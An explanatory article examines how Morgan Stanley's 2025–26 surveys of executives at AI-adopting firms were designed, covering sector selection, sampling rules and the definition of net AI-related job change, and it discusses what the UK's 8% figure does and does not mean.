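# How Morgan Stanley's January 2026 survey of AI-adopting firms was designed

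## What the survey was and what has been published about it

In October 2025 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley interviewed 935 company executives online about how artificial intelligence had affected their firms over the previous 12 months. The firms operated in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Australia, had been using AI for at least a year, and belonged to five sectors in which the bank's analysts expected AI to have large effects soon. The survey is known by the date of its results, January 2026, but the "past 12 months" in its headline figures cover roughly autumn 2024 to autumn 2025.

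The executives said that AI had led their firms to eliminate 11% of jobs and to leave a further 12% unfilled. They also credited AI with new hires equal to 18% of jobs. In Morgan Stanley's *AI’s Impact Accelerates* (2026), the public summary of the survey, the bank put the balance at a net loss of 4% of jobs, next to an average productivity gain of 11.5%. For the UK the net loss was 8%, the largest of the five countries. (The three components, subtracted as they stand, give a loss of 5%. Rounding can account for the missing point.)

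### Who ran the survey, and for whom

Morgan Stanley Research writes about companies, industries and markets for investors. The bank credits the survey's figures to AlphaWise, the department's in-house survey and data team. Daily Research News Online's *Banks Add 'Alternative' Research (That's Us)* (2008) reported the team's launch as a provider of customised market research for hedge fund managers and other clients, at about the same time as a similar venture at Merrill Lynch. WatersTechnology's *Morgan Stanley’s AlphaWise Uses Alt Data to Track Coronavirus*, from spring 2020, when the team was tracking the effects of the coronavirus, describes a unit that served hedge funds through a web portal and drew on web research, visualisation tools and market research.

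This is commercial research for customers who want to know which companies to own, and the choice of industries fits that purpose. According to Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026), the analysts picked industries they thought most likely to benefit from adopting AI, along with industries where investors were strongly interested in AI's effect on employment. Rachel Fletcher, who heads the bank's European sustainability research and co-wrote the study, told Bloomberg that the employment effect had come up in many of her team's recent conversations with investors.

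The survey seems to have asked whether companies that already use AI are getting measurable gains from it, and how far those gains come with fewer staff. Morgan Stanley built its sample to answer these questions for investors. A labour economist or a finance ministry would more likely want to know how many jobs AI has removed from a whole economy, an overlapping question that needs a different sample.

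At the end of its February summary, the bank also advised investors to favour the industries with the largest potential savings, watch whether companies turn efficiency into profit, check their portfolios now for AI adoption, and look at staffing and education companies that could gain from retraining. The executives reported that 27% of employees had been retrained in the past year. In *AI at Work*, an episode of the bank's podcast, Fletcher (2026) pointed out that the European companies cutting headcount most had outperformed those hiring more actively, which she took as a sign that investors reward efficiency.

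The analysts had not expected a net loss. Morgan Stanley's earlier article, *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations*, looked back at electrification and the internet and concluded that AI might well add jobs on balance, though with a great deal of retraining. Stephen Byrd, the bank's global head of thematic and sustainability research, said that the size of the loss surprised the team. This counts slightly in the survey's favour because it suggests that nobody set out to find a loss, but it doesn't show whether the questions were good.

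### The order of publication

Bloomberg had access to the study and reported it on 26 January 2026, in a story that Insurance Journal also carried. The story focused on Britain, reporting that UK firms had lost a net 8% of jobs to AI, twice the international average. They had cut or left unfilled about a quarter of their roles, a similar share to firms elsewhere, but had done far less AI-related hiring. Bloomberg also described the wider context of rising payroll costs, slow growth and unemployment near a five-year high, and quoted Fletcher calling the findings an "early warning sign".

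Morgan Stanley published its own summary on 5 February. It led with productivity and the 4% average, and added details missing from the Bloomberg story: the number of respondents, the three components of the job figure, and results by sector and firm size. The bank listed the countries as the US, Germany, Japan and Australia, and its running text did not mention the British result that had made the news ten days earlier. Fletcher's podcast and the August governance report both include the UK, so the UK's omission from the list is almost certainly a mistake and not a sign of a separate British survey.

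Fletcher's podcast, recorded on 20 February, is the most careful of the three early accounts. She named all five countries, restated the 8% for the UK, and listed other factors that could have enlarged that figure, including higher labour costs and unemployment among younger workers. She said that separating AI from wider economic forces "remains challenging". She also called the result a probable downside case for AI's effect on jobs, because most of the firms had been using AI for more than two years, well past the one-year minimum. Byrd had said much the same in the February summary, using the phrase "worst-case scenario".

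The bank then repeated the survey in other industries. In April 2026 AlphaWise interviewed 808 top executives in banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services, in the same five countries, and Morgan Stanley Research sent clients a report on 11 May. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock as UK Job Losses* gives the results and the bank's labels for the two surveys, "Wave 1" for the earlier one and "Wave 2" for the later. The net job loss in Wave 2 was 5% overall and 6% in the UK, compared with 4% and 8% in Wave 1. Germany had a net gain of 1% in Wave 2.

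*How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), a Morgan Stanley report released on 27 August, contains the plainest public description of the Wave 1 fieldwork, which it describes as 935 online interviews in October 2025. The description appears in two paragraphs of background on productivity, in a report that deals with company directors' AI skills and executives' views on the risks of AI and how to control them. The bank's Institute for Sustainable Investing produced the report, and according to its disclosures the Research department had no part in preparing it. The number of interviews, the countries and the sectors all match the earlier accounts, so there is little reason to doubt the month. The executives were therefore answering before the last quarter of 2025 was over, although people who read about "the past 12 months" in January would naturally have thought of the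 calendar year 2025.

### The basic terms

Morgan Stanley's public accounts use a small vocabulary without defining it. In their ordinary sense the words mean the following.

- A position is *eliminated* when the firm removes the job and the executive gives AI as the reason.
- A position is *not backfilled*, or left unfilled, when the firm does not replace the person who held it, normally after that person has left.
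- *New hires* are people whom, by the executive's account, the firm took on because of AI; the survey expresses them as a percentage of jobs.
- *Net job change* is new hires minus the other two, as a percentage of jobs over the past 12 months. A negative figure is a net job loss.
- *Attribution* is the judgement that AI, and not weak sales or higher wages, caused a change in jobs. Here the executives made that judgement themselves.

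### What is public about the design

Scattered across seven months, the public accounts add up to a fair outline of the survey.

| Detail | What is public | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 935 corporate executives | Morgan Stanley, 5 February |
| Method and month | Online interviews, October 2025 | Morgan Stanley, August |
| Countries | US, UK, Germany, Japan, Australia | Insurance Journal; Fletcher |
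| Sectors | Consumer staples distribution and retail; real estate management and development; transportation; health care equipment and services; automobiles and components | Morgan Stanley, 5 February |
| Rule for inclusion | The firm had used AI for at least one year | Insurance Journal; Morgan Stanley, 5 February |
| Length of AI use | More than two years at most of the firms | Fletcher |
| Job measures | Eliminated, not backfilled, new hires, net change | Morgan Stanley, 5 February |

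The published results also show much of what the questionnaire covered. Executives must have answered questions about productivity, because the February summary groups firms by their gains: nearly half reported 1% to 10%, about a third reported 11% to 20%, and 14% reported more. They must also have answered questions about retraining, redeployment and the experience of the workers affected. Fletcher's remarks on American firms suggest that there were further questions about why companies use AI (to raise productivity, to personalise dealings with customers, to get insights from data faster) and what they use it for, such as search, dashboards and virtual agents. The job figures therefore came from a general survey of AI adoption in which employment was one subject among several.

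Only some of the survey's breakdowns are public. By country, the results range from an 8% loss in the UK to a 2% gain in the US. By sector, car companies had the largest net loss, at 10%, and real estate had a 1% gain. Morgan Stanley gave figures for two firm sizes, a 4% gain at firms with fewer than 49 employees and a 15% loss at firms with 501 to 1,000. The summary has no figure for the sizes in between, or for companies with more than 1,000 employees, if the sample contained any. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the losses rise steadily with size or jump at some point.

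### What is not public

None of the public accounts includes the exact questions the executives were asked. The wording matters a great deal when respondents attribute a percentage of jobs to AI, and without it even small labels are uncertain. In the February summary, "early-career" employees are people with no previous experience, but in Bloomberg's account of the UK results, the early-career jobs most likely to be eliminated require two to five years of experience. The questionnaire may have had several junior bands, with each account using a different one, or someone may have simplified the categories, but the public record doesn't show which.

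Morgan Stanley has also not said publicly whether it recruited the 935 executives from a commercial panel, its own contacts or some other list, how many people it approached, or how many declined. A response rate would help to show whether executives with striking experiences of AI were more likely to take part. It is also unclear whether the 935 executives came from 935 different companies, since two people from one firm could both have qualified.

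Morgan Stanley also has not published how many executives it surveyed in each country or sector, or any quotas it set. An even split would put 187 executives in each country, and about 37 in each sector of each country. The bank has not said whether it weighted the answers, for instance so that a company with 900 employees counted for more than one with 30. It has published no margins of error for the 4% average or for the country figures, which are more affected by chance because they are based on fewer respondents. The exact dates of the October interviews are also unknown, though that matters least.

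Clients may well have some of these answers. Morgan Stanley tells readers who want the May report to ask their representative at the bank, and the full Wave 1 study seems to have been distributed the same way. No public copy is known. *Research AI Rate of Change*, a long report by the same department on AI across sectors and regions, lists Fletcher among its contacts and has a section headed "Survey Methodology". The Wave 1 study could have a similar section that gives the sample sizes and weighting in full.

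## How the five sectors were chosen

Morgan Stanley took the five sectors from its earlier research into profits. In August 2025 its analysts estimated that full adoption of AI would be worth $920 billion a year to the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms. Two months later AlphaWise ran the survey in industries for which the estimates were high.

### The $920 billion estimate

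The analysts built the figure from the bottom up, using pay data and the rates at which AI could automate work. Axios' *AI could save firms nearly $1 trillion a year, study finds* describes the total as net of the estimated cost of implementing AI. The total covers more than job cuts. Stephen Byrd told Axios that some companies would reduce headcount, while others would free employees for work that raises revenue or lowers other costs.

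In its September 2025 article, Morgan Stanley attributed $490 billion of the total to agentic AI, software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. The other $430 billion would come from AI in physical form, such as humanoid robots. Byrd warned that companies would probably take many years to reach these results, and that some might never adopt AI fully.

Two comparisons give the scale. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year*, $920 billion equals about 28% of the index's expected pre-tax earnings for 2026 and 41% of what its companies spend on pay. (The analysts had enough data for only about 90% of the index.)

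### Why thin profits push an industry up the ranking

To compare industries, the analysts divided the estimated yearly benefit by forecast earnings:

AI benefit as a share of earnings = estimated annual benefit from full adoption ÷ forecast 2026 pre-tax earnings

A score of 100% means full adoption would be worth as much as a year's pre-tax profit. Three industries scored above that: consumer staples distribution and retail, real estate management and development, and transportation. Lichtenberg put health care equipment and services, autos, and professional services next. Technology hardware and semiconductors were at the low end.

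To illustrate the measure, suppose AI could save a supermarket chain and a chipmaker the same amount each year.

| | Supermarket chain | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay bill | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of the pay bill AI could save | 10% | 20% |
| Annual saving | $200 million | $200 million |
| Pre-tax profit | $160 million | $4 billion |
| Saving as a share of profit | 125% | 5% |

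The supermarket chain scores 25 times as high as the chipmaker, even though AI could do twice as large a share of the chipmaker's paid work. If a price war cut the chain's profit to $100 million, its score would rise to 200% without any change in what AI could do there.

Lichtenberg's two percentages imply that S&P 500 companies spend about 68 cents on pay for every dollar of pre-tax earnings. An industry where AI could save the average 41% of the pay bill would need to spend about $2.40 on pay per dollar of earnings for the savings to equal 100% of earnings. Shops and transport companies employ many more people per dollar of profit than chipmakers do, which is the reason Lichtenberg gives for the low scores in semiconductors and hardware.

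Morgan Stanley also gave reasons specific to each of the three leading industries. Retailers could use AI to manage their supply chains better, personalise prices and expand their online marketplaces. The analysts judged that AI could automate 37% of tasks in real estate, from sales to running buildings. For transportation, they pointed to drones and delivery robots.

The measure makes sense for investors because it shows where AI could change profits most, but it is a poor guide to where AI will remove the largest share of jobs. If all the savings in the example came from cutting staff at average pay, the supermarket chain would lose 10% of its jobs and the chipmaker 20%. The survey's headline figures are percentages of jobs, so they depend on the share of work that AI takes over, not directly on profit margins.

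### How firmly the ranking is tied to the survey

*Mapping AI's Rate of Change* (Byrd, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a Morgan Stanley report sent out on 11 February, describes the survey as a follow-up to the August 2025 research. The survey covers the five industry groups, listed in the report, where the bank believes AI has the "highest potential value creation".

The bank does not explain in that passage how it measured value creation. It is fairly safe to infer that it used the ratio to earnings rather than the total in dollars, because the survey includes all three industries above 100% and two of the three that Lichtenberg put next. A ranking by total dollars could have been quite different, because it would have favoured industries with very large pay bills, whatever their profits. The bank has not published a cut-off score or explained why it left professional services until the second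 survey. In August 2026 it named investor interest in AI and jobs as another criterion, which may have decided close cases.

In its public summary of February 2026, Morgan Stanley described the five as the sectors most likely to feel "significant near-term impacts" from AI. But the August 2025 ranking assumed full adoption, which the bank expected to take many years, and almost half of the $920 billion depended on robots and other machines. The uses of AI that Fletcher listed for American firms in the survey, such as search and virtual agents, were all software. An industry could therefore have ranked near the top because of what robots might do there in the 2030s, yet had little reason to change its staffing in 2025.

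The ranking was also based on large American companies. AlphaWise applied it to firms in four other countries, and to some firms with only a few dozen employees, but published no check that the same industries would lead among them.

### Potential benefit and present use

Choosing the industries that already used AI most would have produced a different set of sectors. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley's analysts sorted about 3,600 listed companies around the world by their relation to AI. They labeled a company an "adopter" if it was actively using AI to improve its operations, and had another label for companies that both used AI and supplied it to others. In the tables that Byrd and colleagues published, 89% of banks, 84% of makers of household and personal products, and 81% of insurers had one of these two labels.

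The share was lower in the five surveyed industries and varied much more. It was 75% in health care equipment and services, 53% in consumer staples distribution and retail, 50% in transportation, 37% in autos and 8% in real estate management and development. The analysts considered 38% of the 85 real estate companies protected from disruption by AI and thought it was too early to tell for another 32%.

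These labels describe how a stock analyst sees a company's main relation to AI over the next year or two, so a "protected" company may well use some AI. The real estate figure still matters because the survey required at least one year's AI use. That rule would have excluded few companies in banking, but it probably selected an unusual minority in real estate, and the real estate job figures describe that minority.

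### What the sector names cover

The five names come from the Global Industry Classification Standard, or GICS, which the index companies MSCI and S&P Dow Jones Indices use to sort listed companies. MSCI's *Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS®) Methodology* (2026) sets out four levels: 11 sectors, 25 industry groups, 74 industries and 163 sub-industries. Morgan Stanley's February summary calls the five "sectors", but they are industry groups, one level down. The bank used the correct term in its August 2026 report.

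| Industry group | What it contains | Related businesses outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Staples Distribution & Retail | Food shops, pharmacies, food wholesalers, hypermarkets and online marketplaces selling mostly everyday goods | Clothing, furniture and electronics shops; department stores; makers of food and drink |
| Real Estate Management & Development | Developers, property managers and owners that lease out buildings, estate agents, valuers, providers of property data | Real estate investment trusts; housebuilders |
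| Transportation | Airlines, railways, shipping, road haulage, couriers, buses, taxis and ride sharing, airports, ports and toll roads | Cruise lines; makers of lorries and ships; warehousing services |
| Health Care Equipment & Services | Makers of medical devices and supplies, hospitals, nursing homes, laboratories, distributors, managed-care health plans, health technology | Drug makers; biotechnology |
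| Automobiles & Components | Makers of cars, motorcycles, parts and tyres | Car dealers; makers of heavy lorries |

The boundaries can be surprising. In Byrd and colleagues' lists of recommended shares, Walmart belongs to consumer staples retail, but eBay and the used-car seller Carvana belong to a different group, consumer discretionary distribution and retail. The health insurer UnitedHealth shares a group with Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots. (These companies illustrate the categories. Morgan Stanley has not named any firm that took part in the survey.)

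Journalists shortened the sector names in ways that changed which industries they describe. eWeek's *UK Leads Major Economies in AI-Related Job Losses*, for example, lists "consumer staples and retail, real estate, transportation, healthcare equipment, and automobiles". A reader would take "retail" to include fashion chains and department stores, and "consumer staples" to include food manufacturers, but the survey left out all of these. "Healthcare equipment" omits the sector's hospitals, nursing homes and laboratories, which employ far more people than device makers do, and "automobiles" omits parts and tyre makers.

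Morgan Stanley's own description of the sectors is also imprecise. In the August report, the bank said the October 2025 interviews covered "transportation, autos, consumer staples, health care and real estate companies". Unlike eWeek's version, which is too narrow, this one is too broad, because "health care" in GICS is a whole sector that includes the drug industry.

GICS covers only companies that have issued shares or similar securities, and it assigns each one to a single category, usually the business that brings in more than 60% of its revenue. The survey included firms with fewer than 50 employees, hardly any of which would have a GICS code. Morgan Stanley has not said whether the executives picked an industry from a list or AlphaWise assigned one. A company that both makes and sells cars, or runs both pharmacies and clinics, could have ended up in either of two groups.

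### Results by sector

Morgan Stanley has published worldwide results for only two of the five industries, the 10% net loss at car companies and the 1% gain in real estate. For the other three, it has published figures only for Europe, which in this survey means the UK and Germany. According to Fletcher, European car companies lost 13%, possibly in part because of weak sales, and transportation companies lost 3%. She put the remaining sectors at around 6% to 7%.

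Those remaining sectors include real estate, so European real estate firms reported a clear loss while the worldwide figure was a small gain. If each of the five countries supplied the same number of real estate firms, those in the US, Japan and Australia must have reported an average gain of about 6%. The worldwide figure therefore combines widely different results, and whether it is a gain or a loss depends on how many firms AlphaWise interviewed in each country.

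The choice of industries also had a large effect on the 4% headline figure. If each industry carried equal weight, the average loss across the other four would have been about 2.5% without the car companies and a little over 5% without the real estate companies. Swapping one industry for another could have halved the headline figure or raised it by a third, and the bank had other candidates, including professional services.

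Real estate also fits poorly with reading the August 2025 ranking as a forecast of job losses. It was one of the three industries with potential benefits above 100% of earnings, yet it was the industry where firms reported adding jobs. The productivity answers fit the added jobs better, since real estate had the smallest gains of the five industries and health care the largest. But productivity gains varied far less than job changes. Morgan Stanley reported average productivity gains between 8.2% and 12.3% across all ten industry groups in the two surveys, a range of about four percentage points, while net job change ranged over 11 points within the first five groups alone.

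### The second wave

Wave 2 covered five other industry groups in the same countries, so it is the best available test of how much the choice of sectors affected the first result. The Wave 2 figures below come from Pound Sterling Live.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Positions eliminated | 11% | 12% |
| Positions not backfilled | 12% | 15% |
| New hires | 18% | 22% |
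| Net job change | −4% | −5% |
| Net job change, UK | −8% | −6% |
| Net job change, Germany | −4% | +1% |
| Average productivity gain | 11.5% | 9.6% |

The August 2025 ranking cannot explain this second choice of industries, because Wave 2 included semiconductors and technology hardware, which had ranked lowest. Investor interest is the more likely reason, at least for those two. The bank has not said which of its two criteria it used to choose each group.

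Most of the Wave 2 names also match GICS groups. Banks form a separate group from insurers, fund managers and investment banks. Software and services includes IT consultants and data-centre operators. "Professional services" is less clear, because in GICS it is only part of Commercial & Professional Services. The professional part includes management consultants, recruiters, payroll processors and call-centre operators, while the commercial part covers cleaning, security and waste companies. It matters which of these AlphaWise interviewed, because AI can do much more of a call centre's work than a refuse collector's.

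Firms in the second survey reported that they had eliminated or left unfilled 27% of positions, compared with 23% in the first, and their AI-related hiring was also four percentage points higher. Morgan Stanley called this "workforce reshaping", with firms replacing people who left more slowly, especially in junior posts. Employees with less than ten years' experience were the most exposed, although firms also said they would most want to recruit people with two to ten years' experience over the coming year.

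The UK again did worse than average, even though it reported the highest productivity gain of the five countries (10.3%). The bank's European strategists suggested that AI was spreading faster there and that companies were more intent on raising productivity, particularly in software and banking. Pound Sterling Live noted that the study gives no single definitive reason.

The overall net loss changed by no more than one point when the survey moved to five new industries, some of them at the opposite end of the earnings ranking. This makes it unlikely that car companies alone created the finding, and it suggests that executives at AI-adopting firms tend to report a modest net loss. The country figures were less stable. Germany went from a 4% loss to a 1% gain. The absence of car companies is an obvious possible cause, but the bank has not published the German results by industry that would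 be needed to check.

The two waves cannot show whether job losses are growing, because the second covered five different industries. In the six months between them, AI systems also improved and more companies put them to work. The extra point of net job loss could come from those developments, the change of industries, or chance. AlphaWise would have to survey the original five industries again to separate the first two. It is also unclear whether the second survey kept the rule that a firm must have used AI for at least a year. Fifteen of the 25 GICS groups have not been in either survey, including insurance, general retail, media, and hotels and restaurants.

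No third wave is publicly known, and in August 2026 the bank still referred to two sets of interviews. Sina's *AI是引擎还是杀手* ("Is AI an Engine or a Killer?", 2026) reported on 10 November on a newer Morgan Stanley study that measured productivity as output per employee. The bank's analysts found that 12 industries accounted for nearly 90% of the productivity gains, and that employment had begun to shrink in the industries using AI most.

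## Which firms and executives were surveyed

AlphaWise filtered firms by country, industry and how long they had used AI, and required a respondent senior enough to answer on the firm's behalf. The choice of industries came from Morgan Stanley's profit research, but the other filters affected the makeup of the sample at least as much.

### The five countries

The survey's averages confirm that the UK was one of the five countries, as Fletcher said, although Morgan Stanley's web summary doesn't list it. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”* gives the jobs lost and the new hires in each country: 23% and 15% in the UK, 24% and 17% in Japan, 24% and 20% in both Germany and Australia, and 17% and 19% in the US. The simple averages for all five countries are a net job loss of 4.2% and new hires of 18.2%. Without the UK, they are about 3.3% and 19%. Morgan Stanley's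 published averages are 4% and 18%, so they must include the UK, provided that each country counted about equally.

ITPro listed the surveyed countries as "the US, Japan, Germany, and Australia", omitting the UK, but then reported an 8% loss for the UK. The list may have come from a sentence comparing the UK with the other four countries, which is how eWeek correctly used it.

Morgan Stanley has not said how it assigned multinationals to countries. An executive in London might have answered for the company's British staff or for its staff worldwide. If the answer covered staff worldwide, jobs cut in other countries would count towards the UK figure.

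### At least one year of AI use

AlphaWise interviewed the executives in October 2025, so firms had to have been using AI since about October 2024. This cutoff matches the job questions, which covered the past 12 months. A firm that started using AI in the summer of 2025 could have described only a few months of effects.

The rule also keeps a survey of this size from collecting hundreds of blank answers. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a very large sample of American businesses about AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms were using AI in the round that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Of those firms, only 2.3% said AI had increased their employment over the past six months, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. At those rates, a general sample of 935 firms would include about 170 AI users, and only about seven of them would have a change in employment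 to report, which is too few to compare across five countries and five industries.

The cost is that several groups of firms are missing:

- Firms that don't use AI. Some of them may be losing customers, and then staff, to competitors that do.
- Firms that started recently, whose first effects on jobs may differ from later ones.
- Firms that tried AI and gave it up, or that closed.
- Firms less than a year old, which cannot have used AI for a year. If AI makes it easier to start a business, the jobs in those businesses don't appear.

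The share of UK businesses using AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). The 32% comes from 3,503 telephone interviews that the government's researchers carried out between January and April 2026, as described in *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). If both figures are right, at least half of the firms using AI in early 2026 had not been using it a year earlier, and Morgan Stanley's rule would have excluded them. The same survey found that 45% of real estate businesses used AI, so the real estate firms that qualified were probably less unusual than the stock analysts' labels imply.

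Most of the firms in the sample had been using AI for more than two years, so they started before October 2023. At that time, about 12% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026). By that measure, most of the British firms in the survey would be among the first 12% or so to adopt AI.

That comparison assumes that Morgan Stanley and the ONS meant the same thing by "using AI", and the bank's public summary does not define the phrase. The definition can greatly change the result. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and by late 2025 about 10% said yes. In November 2025 it changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 18%. For the same month, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues,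 2026) put the share of American firms using AI at 78%. It counted any firm whose senior executive ticked at least one item on a list of technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles.

A broad definition of AI would let in very different firms in the five industries. A carmaker that had inspected parts with image recognition since 2018 could truthfully claim years of experience with AI, and so could an estate agency where two people wrote property descriptions with a chatbot. The rule, as the bank has described it, sets a minimum for how long a firm has used AI but not for how much. Light use is common. Among UK businesses with ten or more employees that used AI in June 2026, the ONS found that only 10% used it extensively.

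### Who counted as an executive

Morgan Stanley has described the respondents as "corporate executives" but has not published a list of their job titles. The term could cover a chief executive, a finance director, a head of technology or a division manager.

The questions were hard for any one person to answer. The respondent had to know what share of the firm's jobs had been lost, how many posts were still unfilled and how many people had been hired because of AI, as well as how much productivity had risen. A personnel director may know which posts are empty but not what the software does, and the reverse may be true of a head of technology. The owner of a 30-person company can probably answer everything. A respondent at a company of 900 is more likely to guess, and the ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how widely their own staff used AI. The largest job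 losses in the survey came from firms with 501 to 1,000 employees.

Morgan Stanley has not said whether it paid respondents or how it verified that they were executives. It may well have checked identities carefully, and nothing public suggests that it had a problem. For their own survey, Yotzov and colleagues used panels run by central banks and a university. Recruiters for the American and British panels telephone each person to confirm their employer and position, and respondents are not paid. The researchers chose this approach partly because paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in the worst case they cite. A rule such as "at least one year of AI use" gives paid respondents a reason to say they qualify even if they don't.

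### The bank's "worst case"

Byrd and Fletcher both read the results as close to a worst case for jobs. Fletcher's reason was that the surveyed firms had long experience with AI. Firms need time to reorganise work around new software, so their largest cuts might come in the second or third year of using it, and a typical firm has barely begun using AI.

Some official data support her. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that firms in the Census Bureau's survey were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment if they used it in more parts of the business or invested more in adapting their operations to it. In the UK, the ONS found that 6% of businesses using AI to improve their operations had reduced headcount as a result and 1% had increased it.

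But early adopters also tend to be better businesses. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, broader use of AI went with stronger commercial performance. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms using AI were larger, paid more and produced more per employee than those that did not. A company that is winning customers can hire, and can give people new work when AI takes over their old tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pattern. Firms that adopted AI needed fewer people in the occupations most exposed to it, but their higher productivity raised their demand for labour and made up for much of the loss.

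If so, the survey could understate the job losses AI will cause at firms that adopt it later. Suppose AI removes a net 2% of jobs at growing firms and 6% at stagnant ones. If half of early adopters are growing but only a quarter of later adopters are, the average loss is 4% among early adopters and 5% among later ones, even though AI has the same effect on each type of firm in both groups.

Morgan Stanley could test Fletcher's argument by comparing firms that have used AI for one to two years with those that have used it for more than two. Her remark implies that AlphaWise asked how long each firm had used AI, but the bank has published no job figures broken down by length of use.

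"Worst case" is a reasonable description if it refers to all employers in 2025, since most firms had used AI for less time or not at all. It is a poor guide to the future. Byrd warned that the technology was still improving fast, and the second survey, though it covered other industries, found a net loss one point larger.

### From AI-adopting firms to a whole economy

To turn a result for AI-adopting firms into one for a country, let *s* be the share of all workers that those firms employ, and *n* the net percentage change in their jobs. The direct effect on total employment is then:

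direct effect = *s* × *n*

If adopters employ 30% of workers and cut their jobs by 8%, total employment falls by 2.4%.

It is easy to use the wrong number for *s*. Newspapers usually quote the share of firms that use AI, which is lower than the share of workers those firms employ, because large firms adopt AI more often and employ far more people. If one factory with 910 workers uses AI and nine shops with ten workers each don't, only 10% of the firms have adopted AI, but the factory employs 91% of the workers. In the Census Bureau's data for the winter of 2025–26, 18% of American firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. A third measure is the share of workers who use AI themselves, which Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts at about 41% for generative AI in November 2025. Some of those people work for firms that have not formally adopted AI.

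British figures by firm size allow a rough range for *s*. Using ONS data, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, put AI use in 2025 at 24.3% of businesses with fewer than ten employees and 44.4% of those with 250 or more. By June 2026 the ONS figures were 28% and 49%. The share of workers at AI-using firms should lie somewhere between the rates for the smallest and largest businesses. (It could be higher, because the 250-and-over group includes giant companies, which may adopt AI more often than those just above the line.)

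| Country and date | Basis for *s* | *s* | *n* | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025 | Rate at smallest firms | 24.3% | −8% | −1.9% |
| UK, 2025 | Rate at largest firms | 44.4% | −8% | −3.6% |
| UK, June 2026 | Rate at smallest firms | 28% | −8% | −2.2% |
| UK, June 2026 | Rate at largest firms | 49% | −8% | −3.9% |
| US, winter 2025–26 | Share of workers | 32% | +2% | +0.6% |

American adoption has also risen since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all firms used AI in early May. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found rates from 21.1% at firms with five to nine employees to 40.7% at those with 250 or more. At those rates, the American gain would be between 0.4% and 0.8%.

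The 2025 rows suit the survey best because its job figures cover the year to October 2025. Using those figures with a 2026 value of *s* assumes that the newest adopters change their staffing in the same way as the older ones did.

Even the 2025 British rows are probably far too high. They apply the 8% to every firm that uses AI, in every industry, but Morgan Stanley measured it only at firms with at least a year's experience in five industries. If only firms with that much experience behaved like the sample, a better starting point would be the 16% of UK businesses that used AI in early 2025, and the loss would be about 1.3%. If only extensive users did, the starting point would be 3.5% of businesses with ten or more employees (10% of 35%, from the June 2026 figures), and the loss would be about 0.3%. Both starting points are shares of firms, so the shares of workers could be larger. The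 estimate varies more than tenfold depending on which firms the sample represents. British executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, which included firms without AI, put the loss at 0.14% over three years.

The formula also covers only the adopters' own jobs. It leaves out work they win from competitors, jobs at new companies, and how people and firms use the money AI saves them.

### What the 8% means for the UK

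Several headlines left out the calculation. eWeek's was "UK Leads Major Economies in AI-Related Job Losses", and IET's *AI driven job losses hitting UK harder than other big economies* opens by stating that the UK "is losing more jobs to AI". A reader could easily conclude that the UK lost 8% of its jobs to AI. With roughly 34 million people in work, that would be about 2.7 million jobs in a year, a fall that would have been obvious in the official employment figures.

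The 8% is a share of the jobs at the surveyed firms. It is a net figure and includes posts left empty after people moved on, so it does not mean that these firms dismissed 8% of their staff.

Executives at British firms that had used AI for at least a year, across five industries, reported that AI had reduced their firms' jobs by a net 8% on average over 12 months, the largest loss among the five national groups of adopters. Japanese firms reported a net loss of 7%. This ranking covers only firms that had adopted AI, and the ranking for whole economies could differ. For example, if AI-adopting firms employed 40% of workers in Japan and 30% in Britain (invented numbers), the direct loss would be larger in Japan (2.8%) than in Britain (2.4%).

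## How net job change was defined

The UK's 8% net loss is the difference between new hires, at 15% of jobs, and the 23% that firms eliminated or left unfilled. Morgan Stanley's public accounts contain no written formula, but the February summary explains the American gain as "more hiring due to AI than roles eliminated or not backfilled", which amounts to this:

net job change = new hires − (positions eliminated + positions not backfilled)

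Each term is a percentage of jobs over 12 months and covers only changes that the executive attributed to AI. The figures ITPro published for all five countries fit the formula exactly, so the bank almost certainly calculated the net change rather than asking for it directly.

It is unclear whether the executives calculated the percentage change from the number of jobs at the start of the year or at the end. If a firm shrinks from 40 jobs to 20, the loss is 50% of the starting number but 100% of the final number. The choice hardly matters for changes of a few per cent, but it matters more for small firms, which can easily double or halve in a year.

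### Why unfilled posts count

A firm can shrink without laying anyone off. If 100 people resign or retire and the firm replaces only 60 of them, it has 40 fewer staff.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) defines layoffs and discharges as involuntary departures that the employer initiates. American employers recorded 62.8 million departures in 2025, of which 21.2 million were layoffs and discharges and 38.0 million were resignations. The rest were mainly due to retirement, death, disability or transfer within a firm. A count of layoffs and discharges therefore covers about a third of departures, and it misses every job that a firm leaves unfilled after any other kind of departure.

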